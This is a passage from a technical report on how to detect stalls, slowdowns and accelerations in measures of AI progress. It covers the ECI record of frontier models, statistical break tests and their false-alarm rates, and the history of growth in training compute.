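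To explain this, they built a model in which every solution consists of many components, each with its own score. An innovator can either reset, which replaces all the components with new random ones, or refine, which keeps the best solution so far and redraws a single component until it improves. After each successful refinement, the innovator moves on to the next component, which may be easy to improve, so successes cluster. If the current component is already very good, refinements keep failing and the record stands until one succeeds or a reset beats it.

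After n attempts in total, of which the last q brought no record, the chance that at least w more will pass without one is approximately

P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1 / (1 + w/n) · 1 / (1 + w/q).

If a task has had 1,000 attempts and the last 50 failed to set a record, the chance of at least 50 more failures before the next record is 48%. The chance of at least 150 more is 22%, and of at least 450 more, 7%. If records instead arrived randomly at a constant average rate of one every 50 attempts, the chance of at least 150 more failures would be 5%, and at least 450 more would be almost impossible.

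In this model, pauses have no normal length. The median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far, so six months without a record is weak evidence that the next six will bring none. It is less clear how strongly this applies to AI models. Yin and Wang measured waits in attempts, and the same number of attempts takes less time when more developers are competing. Their formula is for long series, but their AI tasks average only 27 attempts each. Part of the link between past and future waits could also come from mixing fast and slow tasks, since a task with a long wait is more likely to be a slow one.

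Access to the best solution also affected how often competitors set records. In programming contests that switched between open and closed phases, competitors set about 2.3 times as many records in the open phases. Yin and Wang suggest that AI developers who can't see the leading model depend on rarer, larger improvements to overtake it.

### GPT-4's year at the top of the index

The longest pause in the public ECI record lasted 352 days, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, to Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Claude 3 Opus raised the record by 0.8 points, from 125.8 to 126.6, in the edition of the index that Epoch AI used in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and by only 0.3 points, from 126.2 to 126.5, in a later Epoch AI edition. Whether this pause counts as a stall depends on the rule used to define one.

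The pause counts as a stall if the minimum is nine months without a new record, but it is two weeks too short if the minimum is twelve. If tiny improvements were excluded by requiring a new leader to beat the old one by at least 2 points, the pause would last until May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and would be a stall under the twelve-month rule too.

This rule ignores the size of the steps. The edition with the 0.8-point gain includes some models from before 2023, and in it GPT-3.5 led for 364 days before GPT-4 beat it by 7 points. The nine-month rule would therefore give two consecutive stalls, despite the 7-point rise between them. The 2022 scores are very uncertain, so Epoch AI starts its own comparison of leads with GPT-4.

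**Minimum growth.** Suppose a stall means a gain of less than 4 points over the previous twelve months, about half the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period before April 2024. The twelve-month window included GPT-4's large jump until March 14, 2024. An analyst applying the rule at the time would first have reported a stall on that date, two weeks after Claude 3 Opus set a new record.

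The date the stall ends depends on the edition. In the earlier edition, the stall ends on May 24, 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3. The later edition gives a September version of that model a similar score, so the stall lasts until OpenAI's o1-mini comes out on September 12.

**Segmented fit.** The 17 record-setters in the earlier edition run from December 2021 to November 2025. Fitting separate straight lines to them and choosing the number of breaks by BIC gives opposite answers depending on the minimum number of points required per line.

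With at least four data points per line, the best fit has two breaks. Its middle line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and rises 1.7 points a year, which is a stall by the 4-point threshold. This fit's BIC is 30.5, compared with 50.4 for a single line.

If each line must cover at least five data points, there is no room for that middle line. The first line has to include GPT-4, and the second starts with Claude 3 Opus. Their slopes are almost the same, 14.6 and 16.0 points a year, but the second line starts about 14 points below where the first would have been by then. This fit shows the pause as a drop between two growth phases, not as a flat phase. The BIC is 41.9.

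The better BIC of the four-point fit isn't very convincing. Its first line covers only four models, released within 97 days, and rises at 45 points a year, and BIC penalizes extra breaks too lightly in a series this short. Epoch AI's own fit required the two lines to meet, which rules out a level shift. That fit has a BIC of 47.0 and a break in April 2024, and the pause falls within a slower phase of 8.3 points a year.

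| Rule | Result in the earlier edition |
|---|---|
| No record for at least 9 months | Stall from March 2023 to February 2024 |
| No record for at least 12 months | No stall |
| No record by at least 2 points for 12 months | Stall from March 2023 to May 2024 |
| Gain under 4 points in the past 12 months | Stall reported from March to May 2024 |
| Separate lines, at least 4 points each | Stall from March 2023 to May 2024 |
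| Separate lines, at least 5 points each | No stall, but a downward level shift |
| Two joined lines | No stall, but a slower phase until April 2024 |

All of these rules treat the scores as exact. In the earlier edition, GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7 and Claude 3 Opus's from 118.3 to 131.0. The later edition narrows them to 120.8 to 130.1 and 122.1 to 128.9 (90% intervals), but they are still far wider than the difference between the models. If the two errors were independent, the true change would lie between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 would be ordinary growth for the time, since Epoch AI puts the trend for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year. The two models share many benchmarks, so their errors probably aren't independent and the real range may be narrower. Even so, the scores alone aren't enough to establish that the frontier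 stood still.

The length of the wait isn't conclusive either. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days. If leads ended at a constant random rate with that median, each would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 352 days, as GPT-4's did, and there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of the 18 lasted that long. That chance would be higher if waits were as irregular as Yin and Wang found. There may also have been few serious challengers. The later edition lists more than 50 other models released during GPT-4's lead, but many were small open models that had no prospect of overtaking it.

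### Stating the rule in advance

An analyst who looked at the ECI record before choosing a row from the table could defend almost any conclusion. Anyone claiming that AI progress has stalled, or will stall, should therefore specify four things before looking at the data.

- **Series:** which measure and which edition of it, which models are eligible, and by how much a model must beat the record to count.
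- **Window:** the start and end dates, or a rolling period such as the last twelve months. Chip performance per dollar, for example, looks flat only if the window ends by mid-2024.
- **Minimum length:** how long the slow period must last, and the fewest data points that can support a separate trend line.
- **Threshold:** the growth rate below which the series counts as stalled, either in fixed units or as a fraction of an earlier rate.

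The window and threshold also have to suit the size of the measurement errors. Recent scores are more precise than GPT-4's, but the difference between two leading models is still uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the frontier should gain 3.5 points in three months, so we couldn't reliably distinguish a three-month stall from normal growth using the scores. Over twelve months it should gain 14 points, and a gain below 4 would be hard to attribute to measurement error.

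## How often do these methods raise false alarms or miss a change?

Researchers can't measure a detector's error rate on real AI data, because nobody knows for certain when the underlying trend changed. They can instead generate artificial series, choose the date and size of the change themselves, and count how often the detector is wrong. Ho and colleagues did this for speed-ups in AI capability.

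### The test on artificial data

In their example, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Each model's capability is a point on a rising line plus random noise. At the start of 2027, the line becomes steeper by a chosen factor, while the difficulty of the 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the S-shaped equation behind the ECI turns its capability into scores. Scores below 5% or above 95% are excluded.

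The detector estimates the models' capabilities from the scores alone, fits a trend with one break to the capabilities of the frontier models, and estimates the date of the break. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the break divided by the slope before it exceeds a threshold.

When all models sped up by a factor of two and noise was at its baseline, detecting the change took two to three months.

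| Condition | Range | Effect on the time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5 to 4 times the baseline | 4.1 times longer at the highest level than at the lowest |
| Share of models that speed up | 25% or 100% | 27% faster when all models speed up |
| Size of the speed-up | 2×, 4× or 8× | Small, with 4× slightly faster than 2× or 8× |

The detector raised a false alarm in 38% of series with no acceleration, on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation window.

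The effect of noise is about what a simple calculation predicts. Suppose that r models a year come out after the break and that each typically lies a distance σ from the trend. After T years, the standard error of the new slope is roughly

σ√12 / (√r · T^(3/2)).

If σ rises eightfold, T must rise by a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, to keep the error the same. The simulation gave 4.1.

By the same formula, larger speed-ups should be much quicker to detect, because a bigger change in slope is visible even when the error is bigger. Ho and colleagues were surprised to find almost no such effect, and they don't explain it. Perhaps noise causes many of the early alarms, in which case the size of the speed-up would hardly matter.

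### What the simulation leaves out

Two to three months is probably too optimistic for real data. The simulation has 60 models a year, roughly the rate in the real dataset, but nearly all the simulated models lie close to the trend. The example noise level is 0.05 capability units, about a month of progress at the usual 0.55 units a year. Real developers also release many small models far behind the frontier, which provide little information about its slope.

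According to the formula, with 60 models a year and noise of 0.05, a doubling of the slope reaches twice its standard error after 2.3 months. The public ECI record has had about seven new leaders a year since early 2024. If each lies about 2 points off the trend, a doubling from 14 to 28 points a year takes about six months to reach twice its standard error. The six-month estimate assumes that the analyst already knows the old slope and the date of the break, and detection would take longer otherwise.

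The simulation also assumes that noise is independent from model to model and normally distributed, although three of four statistical tests found that the real residuals weren't consistent with a normal distribution. It assigns benchmarks at random, while developers choose which results to publish. Its trend never makes a one-off jump, so we don't know how often a jump would set off the alarm.

The conditions in the paper's appendix, which include speed-ups of 2.5× and 5×, differ from those in the main text. The appendix also lacks the detailed analysis of false alarms that the main text refers to, so it is unclear which conditions produced the 14% figure and which produced the 54% figure.

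### How much should we trust an alarm?

A false-alarm rate of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of alarms are right. That also depends on how common real accelerations are and how often the detector catches them. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a real acceleration in the period under study, and that the detector catches 90% of real ones. In 1,000 such periods, 200 have a real acceleration and the detector catches 180. The other 800 have none, but 304 of them produce an alarm anyway. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

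180 / (180 + 304) = 37%.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 54% | 29% |
| 38% | 37% |
| 14% | 62% |
| 5% | 82% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 20 of the 516 periods without an alarm have a real acceleration, so the probability of an acceleration falls from 20% to 4%.

Both the 20% and the 90% are assumptions. Ho and colleagues report how quickly the detector caught accelerations but not what share of them it caught, and 90% may be too high. If the slope exactly doubles and the threshold is also a factor of two, an unbiased estimate will fall below the threshold about half the time, however much data there is. On the real record, the estimate was 1.95, just under the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more accelerations but raise more false alarms.

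Ho and colleagues call their detection method "ad hoc" and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A second alarm from a different index would raise the probability from 37% to 58% if the two indexes had the same error rates and their errors were independent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because AI indexes tend to cover the same models and often share benchmarks.

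### Bootstrap resampling

A bootstrap generates artificial series from the real data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what the noise looks like. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used one to test for a break in how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given result with the time the best human expert needed. The F statistic peaked at 26.5 on December 11, 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2.

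To see how often noise alone would produce such a peak, they fitted one straight line and recorded each point's distance from it. They then made 3,000 series without a break by adding randomly drawn distances back onto the line, and ran the whole search on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 produced an F as large as 26.5.

Their second measure compares a model's final score with the expert's, regardless of computing time. Its largest F was 7.2, above Andrews' 5% threshold of 5.86 for long series. But 12% of the artificial series also reached 7.2, so they didn't count it as a break.

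Drawing the distances at random removes any correlation between successive errors, so the threshold is too low if the real errors are correlated. An analyst can draw blocks of neighboring points instead, but a series of about 20 models provides only a few blocks.

A bootstrap can also measure the uncertainty in a break's estimated date. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' attempts at them 1,000 times, recalculated every score, and searched for the break again. It fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. They estimated that the compute multiplier doubled every 3.0 months after the break, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date in advance narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, so treating an estimated date as known also makes an analyst overconfident about the slope. Resampling the same eight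 tasks can't show whether other kinds of tasks would have produced a break.

### Leave-one-out stability

In a leave-one-out check, the analyst repeats the analysis with each point removed in turn. If the break disappears without one particular model, it depends on that model. For a recent break, it's worth removing the newest models together. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest, 82% of their bootstrap draws still had a significant break, compared with at least 91% in every other variation they tried.

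The range of leave-one-out results can understate an estimate's margin of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons of seven models on METR's old and new task suites. It estimates that a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite has 2^1.206, or about 2.3, times the other's horizon on the new one. Leaving out one model at a time gave exponents from 1.126 to 1.275, but the 95% confidence interval was more than twice as wide, from 1.021 to 1.390. Any two leave-one-out samples share five of the seven models, so their results can't differ much.

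The check also can't detect an error that affects all the points. If a task suite favors recent models, the bias remains whichever model the analyst removes.

### Expanding-window cross-validation

Cross-validation tests a curve on data that the analyst didn't use to fit it. In the expanding-window version, the analyst fits the curve to the earliest points and forecasts the later ones, then adds the next point to the fit and repeats. A curve that follows the noise too closely usually forecasts badly, so a more flexible curve doesn't automatically score better.

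Cross-validation and BIC can rank curves differently, as in the invented eight-point series used earlier to explain the break tests. Cross-validation here starts with the first four points and forecasts one point ahead. The typical error is 1.2 doublings for a straight line, 1.1 for two separate lines with a searched break date, and 0.9 for a quadratic. The two lines had a better BIC than the quadratic, but they forecast worse because the second line initially rests on only two points, which makes its forecasts erratic. Cross-validation therefore shows which curve would have forecast best, which isn't necessarily the one with the right shape.

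Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this method to eight types of curve and judged them mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead, a criterion chosen in advance. It also used a leave-one-out check, which reran the comparison with some of the data removed each time. A curve remained in contention if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

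Many of the forecasts cover the same months, so they are not independent tests. The ECI forecasts all start in June 2024 or later, after the break that Ho and colleagues estimated at April 2024, so they mostly test which curve best describes the faster period. The choice of curves also involved hindsight. One curve has separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, a split that few analysts would have thought of in June 2024.

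### The September 2024 backtest

In a backtest, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier up to the start of September 2024, extended it over the following year, and compared this forecast with what happened. The forecast was slightly too low. All the models that set records after the cutoff were reasoning models, and the researchers think the rapid adoption of reasoning explains the underestimate.

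They had deliberately chosen a date just before the first reasoning models, a choice they call "in some sense maximally pessimistic". We therefore can't judge from this miss how wrong such forecasts usually are. But it suggests that a straight line can stay fairly close for a year even when a major new technique has just arrived. The forecast was further off when it included the sparser data from before 2023.

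### Refitting with the data available at the time

New benchmark results can change old ECI scores, so a strict backtest would also use the scores as they stood on the forecast date. Ho and colleagues don't mention refitting their index for the backtest, so the scores used for the 2024 forecast may already reflect later results.

To limit hindsight, the analyst removes every model, benchmark and score from after a chosen date, refits the index and runs the detector. Moving the date forward month by month shows when the alarm would first have gone off, and whether later data would have cancelled it. The analyst needs to know when each score came out, because some models are tested on a benchmark months after their release. Refitting doesn't remove all hindsight, since the analyst still chooses the detector and its threshold knowing what happened.

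Jaffe and Sherburn designed their compute multiplier so that old scores stay fixed when new models arrive. They compare each model with one of three permanent references: GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.

### Placebo dates

When someone links a break to an event, it helps to run the same test on dates when nothing notable happened. If the test gives equally strong results for these placebo dates, the original result is weak evidence that the event mattered.

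In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested each month of 2022 for a change. Four months contained a milestone: the launches of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and the launch of ChatGPT. The other eight were placebos. For each month, they compared one model of the surrounding 24 months of data with separate models of the two halves. A higher score meant the separate models did better.

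The best month was February, a placebo. ChatGPT's launch month, November, ranked 11th of 12. On average, the milestone months scored −2.09 and the placebos −2.26, which is almost the same. (The paper says that no milestone ranked in the top three, but its own table puts DALL-E 2 second.)

These results don't show that ChatGPT made no difference to AI capabilities. The series were counts of newly published AI patents and Google searches for AI terms, not benchmark scores. The test also compared only twelve months, too few to give strong evidence. If each month were equally likely to rank first, ChatGPT's month would have an 8% chance, and getting that below 5% would take more than 20 months.

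Adding candidate dates helps less if they are close together, because a real break also raises the scores of nearby placebo dates. An analyst testing the release of o1-preview as a break in the ECI should therefore include dates well before and after it, but the frontier series is so short that there are few to choose from.

### Missed changes and stalls

A real change is easy to miss in a short series. For example, Epoch AI's index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a reliable test.

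*How Short Is Too Short?* (Li, 2026), a preprint produced with the help of an AI research system, simulates series of 10 to 50 points with sudden changes in level. For a single change, BIC chose the right number of breaks at least 80% of the time only when the series had 30 or more points and the jump was at least twice the size of the noise. Li concludes that BIC tends to miss changes, but in series of 10 to 20 points it probably also added breaks that didn't exist. In those series it was right less than 80% of the time even when the jump was five times the noise, and a jump that large is almost impossible to miss.

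Correlated errors make changes harder to detect. Raising the threshold can bring the false-alarm rate back down, but in simulations in *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), a test corrected this way missed many more real changes when the correlation was strong.

Ho and colleagues tested the detector only on artificial speed-ups. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for stalls, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a halt in progress among four plausible types of scenario for 2030. The error rates for speed-ups don't apply to stalls, because a complete stall adds no points to a frontier series and the detector would have nothing to fit its second line to.

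Partial slowdowns are also harder to detect than speed-ups. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A similar slowdown in the ECI would lower the trend from 14 to 7 points a year, a change half the size of a doubling to 28. If new records also came half as often, the earlier formula implies the slowdown would take about a year to reach twice its standard error, compared with six months for the doubling.

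*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) predicts a plateau in the near future from fitted S-curves, but this forecast still needs checking. There are so few models that the paper evaluates the curves on the same data used to fit them.

The simulation by Ho and colleagues could be adapted to test several definitions of a stall, such as nine months without a record or a gain of less than 4 points in a year. Researchers could make the slope fall in 2027 instead of rising, and then apply each definition. Applying the same definitions to series with steady growth would show how often each one produces a false alarm.

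## Which phases does the record of training compute show?

Estimates of training compute go back to the 1950s, further than any other series on AI progress. Analysts agree that growth sped up in the early 2010s, when researchers took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They disagree about what happened afterwards, largely because their datasets include different models.

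### A trend that didn't last

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, in 2017. Where possible, Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute by counting the operations in a system's design and multiplying by the number of training examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods gave results within 10% of each other.

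"AI and Compute" found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5× a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000-fold in about five years. Its estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two to three, which was precise enough to measure growth that large. An addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law.

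The fast trend soon ended. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) estimates that staying on the trend until the time of its writing would have taken a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated that GPT-3's training compute was below the trend by a factor of about 5.5 when it was released, equivalent to eight months of growth at the old rate. They argued that the trend would have to break well before 2026 anyway, because by then a single training run would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

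Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had done so after GPT-3, GPT-4 would have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2023, about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. They also expected the field to turn partly away from adding compute, but the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing by 4× to 5× a year.

### One trend or two?

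Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 milestone systems, mostly chosen for being highly cited, historically important or better than earlier systems. They described three trends:

| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
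| 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

The last two periods overlap because they cover different types of model. The large-scale group consists of systems that large companies trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than was usual at the time. It starts with AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero.

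Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models published within about two years. Lower thresholds changed the doubling time only slightly, to between 10 and 12 months. They warned that the slower growth of the large-scale group might still be noise.

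A comparison in their appendix shows why they preferred two trends. Across all 31 models from AlexNet to the end of 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Across the 62 models after that, it doubled every 4.5 months. A single line through the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than for either part.

This is possible because the second line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends, at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 10²¹. The drop at the end of 2017 probably comes from a change in the mix of models, not from developers shrinking their training runs. The first period ends with a cluster of very large Go programs, while the second has many models of ordinary size. An analyst who looked only at the two slopes would see a slight slowdown and miss the drop.

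### Four curves through the same points

Two years later, Sevilla and Roldán repeated the analysis for Epoch AI with 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 estimates in the 2022 analysis. They fitted four curves to the logarithm of compute: a straight line, a continuous line with a kink, two separate lines and a hyperbola. For the curves with a break, they chose the break date that gave the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten models on each side.

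They also ran a tenfold cross-validation, which splits the models into ten groups and predicts each group from a curve fitted to the other nine. Unlike the expanding-window version, it mostly predicts models from others released both before and after them, so it tests how well a curve fills gaps but provides little evidence of how well it forecasts.

Finally, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the models and refitted every curve to each. These samples show how much the result depends on which models are in the data. They don't give a false-alarm rate, because they still contain the break. They also favor the more flexible curves somewhat, since BIC counts a model that appears twice in a sample as two independent observations.

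For all notable models, the straight line had the lowest BIC, with training compute growing 4.1× a year (90% interval 3.7× to 4.6×). The BIC was 6 points higher for the kink and 9 points higher for the separate lines, although each did better than the straight line in more than 40% of the bootstrap samples. The hyperbola's BIC was only 3 points higher, and its cross-validation error was slightly lower. Epoch AI therefore couldn't rule out that growth was accelerating, but had no good reason to prefer a more complicated curve.

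The results were different for frontier models, which Sevilla and Roldán defined as those among the ten largest by compute at release. A single line fitted to these models shows compute growing 5.3× a year, but both curves with a break fit the data much better, and they outperformed the line in every bootstrap sample.

### What two Go programs do to the slowdown

The size of the slowdown depends on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. Sevilla and Roldán ran the frontier analysis with and without them. (BIC values are comparable only within a column, because the two columns use different data.)

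| Curve | BIC with both | Recent growth | BIC without | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 239.3 | 5.3× a year | 222.4 | 5.3× a year |
| Kink | 201.4 | 3.3× from January 2018 | 201.5 | 4.2× from January 2018 |
| Two separate lines | 195.1 | 4.4× from June 2018 | 203.2 | 4.8× from August 2018 |
| Hyperbola | 276.1 | – | 261.6 | – |

Epoch AI leaves the two programs out of its main result, which is that growth slowed to 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×) around the start of 2018. The uncertainty range for that date is October 2016 to August 2019. With both programs included, the article gives 3.3× a year as the best fit, but its appendix reports a lower (better) BIC for the separate lines, with recent growth of 4.4× a year.

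The 3.3× figure comes from requiring the two lines to meet at the break. Both programs lie far above the trend just before the break, so the second line has to start high and rise slowly to reach the models of 2024. If the lines don't have to meet, the second can start lower, and it rises almost as fast as it does when the programs are excluded. So the two outliers mostly create a jump, and they seem to change the growth rate only when the fit doesn't allow one.

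The effect is larger still in a series of only record-setting models. The largest training run grew by about 2.3× a year from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023, but by 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Between 2017 and 2020 it grew by only half in total, which would count as a stall under most of the definitions discussed earlier. That stall disappears if the two Go programs are excluded. When Sevilla and colleagues left them out in 2022, the number of record-setting models since 2016 rose from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to beat them.

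Epoch AI excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual for machine learning. That was a reasonable argument in 2024, but reasoning models now also learn partly by reinforcement learning on their own attempts at problems. An analyst repeating the exercise today therefore couldn't dismiss this kind of compute as unusual.

### How solid is the 2018 break?

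Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown using a different definition of the frontier, which includes any model with at least 10% of the previous record's compute. A kinked line had a BIC 32 points lower than a straight one. This definition is more sensitive to outliers, because one exceptional run raises the threshold for every later model until the record is broken.

Sevilla and Roldán varied the size of their frontier from the top 5 to the top 20. At every size, two separate lines fit better than a single line, by 38 to 53 BIC points on average, and overall growth stayed between 5.2× and 5.4× a year. This check appears to include the two Go programs, since its figures for the top ten are close to those in the left half of the table. It therefore shows that the size of the frontier has little effect on the results, but it doesn't show that the break is equally strong without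 the outliers.

Changing the kind of definition matters more. With the threshold from 2022, which compares each model with others from about the same time, frontier growth since 2010 would have been 3.7× a year instead of 5.3×, possibly because there are few models from the early 2010s. Sevilla and colleagues had 20 for 2010 to 2016 and 79 for the six years after. When there are few models, fairly ordinary ones can make the top ten, while later only the very largest do. This would make the frontier rise faster at first and then slow down, even if developers' budgets grew steadily. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the break also appears in the top five.

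Without the Go programs, the evidence from cross-validation is weak. The average squared error is 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kink and 0.54 for the separate lines. For Google DeepMind's largest models, Sevilla and Roldán kept the straight line because it had the lower cross-validation error, even though two separate lines scored 34 points better on BIC.

They also didn't try a curve that slows down gradually. Their only smooth alternative, the hyperbola, bends upward, so it was bound to fit poorly to a series whose growth slowed. The comparison is good evidence that frontier growth was slower after the late 2010s than before, but much weaker evidence that it changed suddenly in 2018.

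By this report's definitions, this was a slowdown, not a stall. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models grew 6.9× a year up to June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months. At the later rate of 4.2× a year, it doubles every 5.8 months. The slope on the log scale fell by about a quarter, or slightly more, because the earlier period includes two years after the break.

### Why growth might have slowed

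Epoch AI's explanation is that early deep learning used very little of the computing power available. Once researchers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of the chips that already existed. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. Sevilla and Roldán call this plausible but aren't confident in it.

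This fits OpenAI's description of the period, in which most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Going from 8 chips to 100 is mainly a software problem, which researchers can solve faster than a company can build a data center.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues suggested other causes for the slower growth of large-scale models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of training across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The chip shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018.

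### Language models catch up

Language models had a separate slowdown. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, when the Transformer design behind most current models appeared, to May 2024. That is more than twice the rate for all notable models, and BIC did not support adding a break to the trend.

Training compute for the ten largest language models shows a break around June 2020, with an uncertainty interval from April 2019 to December 2021. After the break, compute grew 5.0× a year if the trend lines before and after it are joined, and 6.7× a year if they are fitted separately. The two fits differ by 0.6 BIC points, too little to determine which growth rate is right.

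Epoch AI thinks the training compute of language models grew faster at first because it started far below that of the largest AI systems. Language models had caught up by the time of GPT-3, and from then on their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier. Their slowdown is therefore consistent with steady growth in the largest training runs of any kind. An analyst with data only on language models could easily mistake it for a slowdown across the whole field.

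### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

To check its summary figure of 4× to 5× growth a year, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) and calculated how large the biggest later training runs should have been at that rate.

| Model | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

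The match is good, but Sevilla and Roldán had used both models to estimate the growth rate, so they also asked what someone could have predicted in June 2020. The data up to then gave growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the frontier. These rates imply 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ for Gemini Ultra. The compute estimates for both models fall within these ranges, but the range for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of 15. A forecaster in 2020 would have been right to expect continued growth but very unsure of its rate.

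### Fewer breaks in total computing power

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the total computing power installed in the United States rather than the compute used in training runs. They based the estimate on yearly investment, the price of computation and the rate at which equipment wears out. This total doubled roughly every two years, almost entirely because computation got cheaper. They did not find the same clear changes in growth rate that others had found in training runs.

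The two findings are compatible. The compute of one run depends on four quantities:

training compute = total computing power × share used for AI × share of that used for one run × length of the run.

A break can come from any of them. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that the share used for AI was constant, but thought it had probably grown. As a rough indicator, they compared the chip company Nvidia's revenue with total US investment in computer equipment. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of that investment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

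Even that increase is small compared with the gap between the two series. Growth of 4.1× a year for twelve years multiplies training compute by more than 20 million, while a doubling every two years multiplies total computing power by 64. The gap is a factor of about 350,000, and the rise in Nvidia's share accounts for a factor of six. Nvidia's revenue may understate the shift, since its chips do more arithmetic per dollar, but most of the remainder must have come from single runs that used a much larger share of the available hardware and ran for longer. This supports the idea that early deep learning had a lot of room to grow. It also means that the fast growth can't last forever unless chip production grows faster, because no run can use more than all the chips.

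Douglas and Verstyuk also looked at the "AI winters", the periods of reduced funding from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Neither period stood out as an exception in their model, which predicts papers, patents and benchmark results from computing power and the number of researchers. But their data have only one point per decade before 2000, so a six-year winter could fall almost entirely between two points.

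OpenAI likewise saw little effect of the AI winters on training compute. That record is sparse too, since the 19 models that Sevilla and colleagues used for 1952 to 2010 average one every three years. Neither series shows a long-lasting interruption, but we can't conclude from either that growth was steady through the winters.

### Could anyone see a stall now?

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The estimate is the slope of a single line fitted to more than six years of data, so it isn't very sensitive to recent changes. If compute had grown 5× a year for five and a half years and then stopped growing for one year, with models released evenly throughout, the fitted line would still rise by about 4.5× a year, well inside the interval.

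A shorter window would show a change in growth sooner but give much noisier estimates. In the 2024 analysis, 27 months of data on all notable models gave an estimated growth rate of 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. That interval includes both a severe slowdown and a return to OpenAI's old trend.

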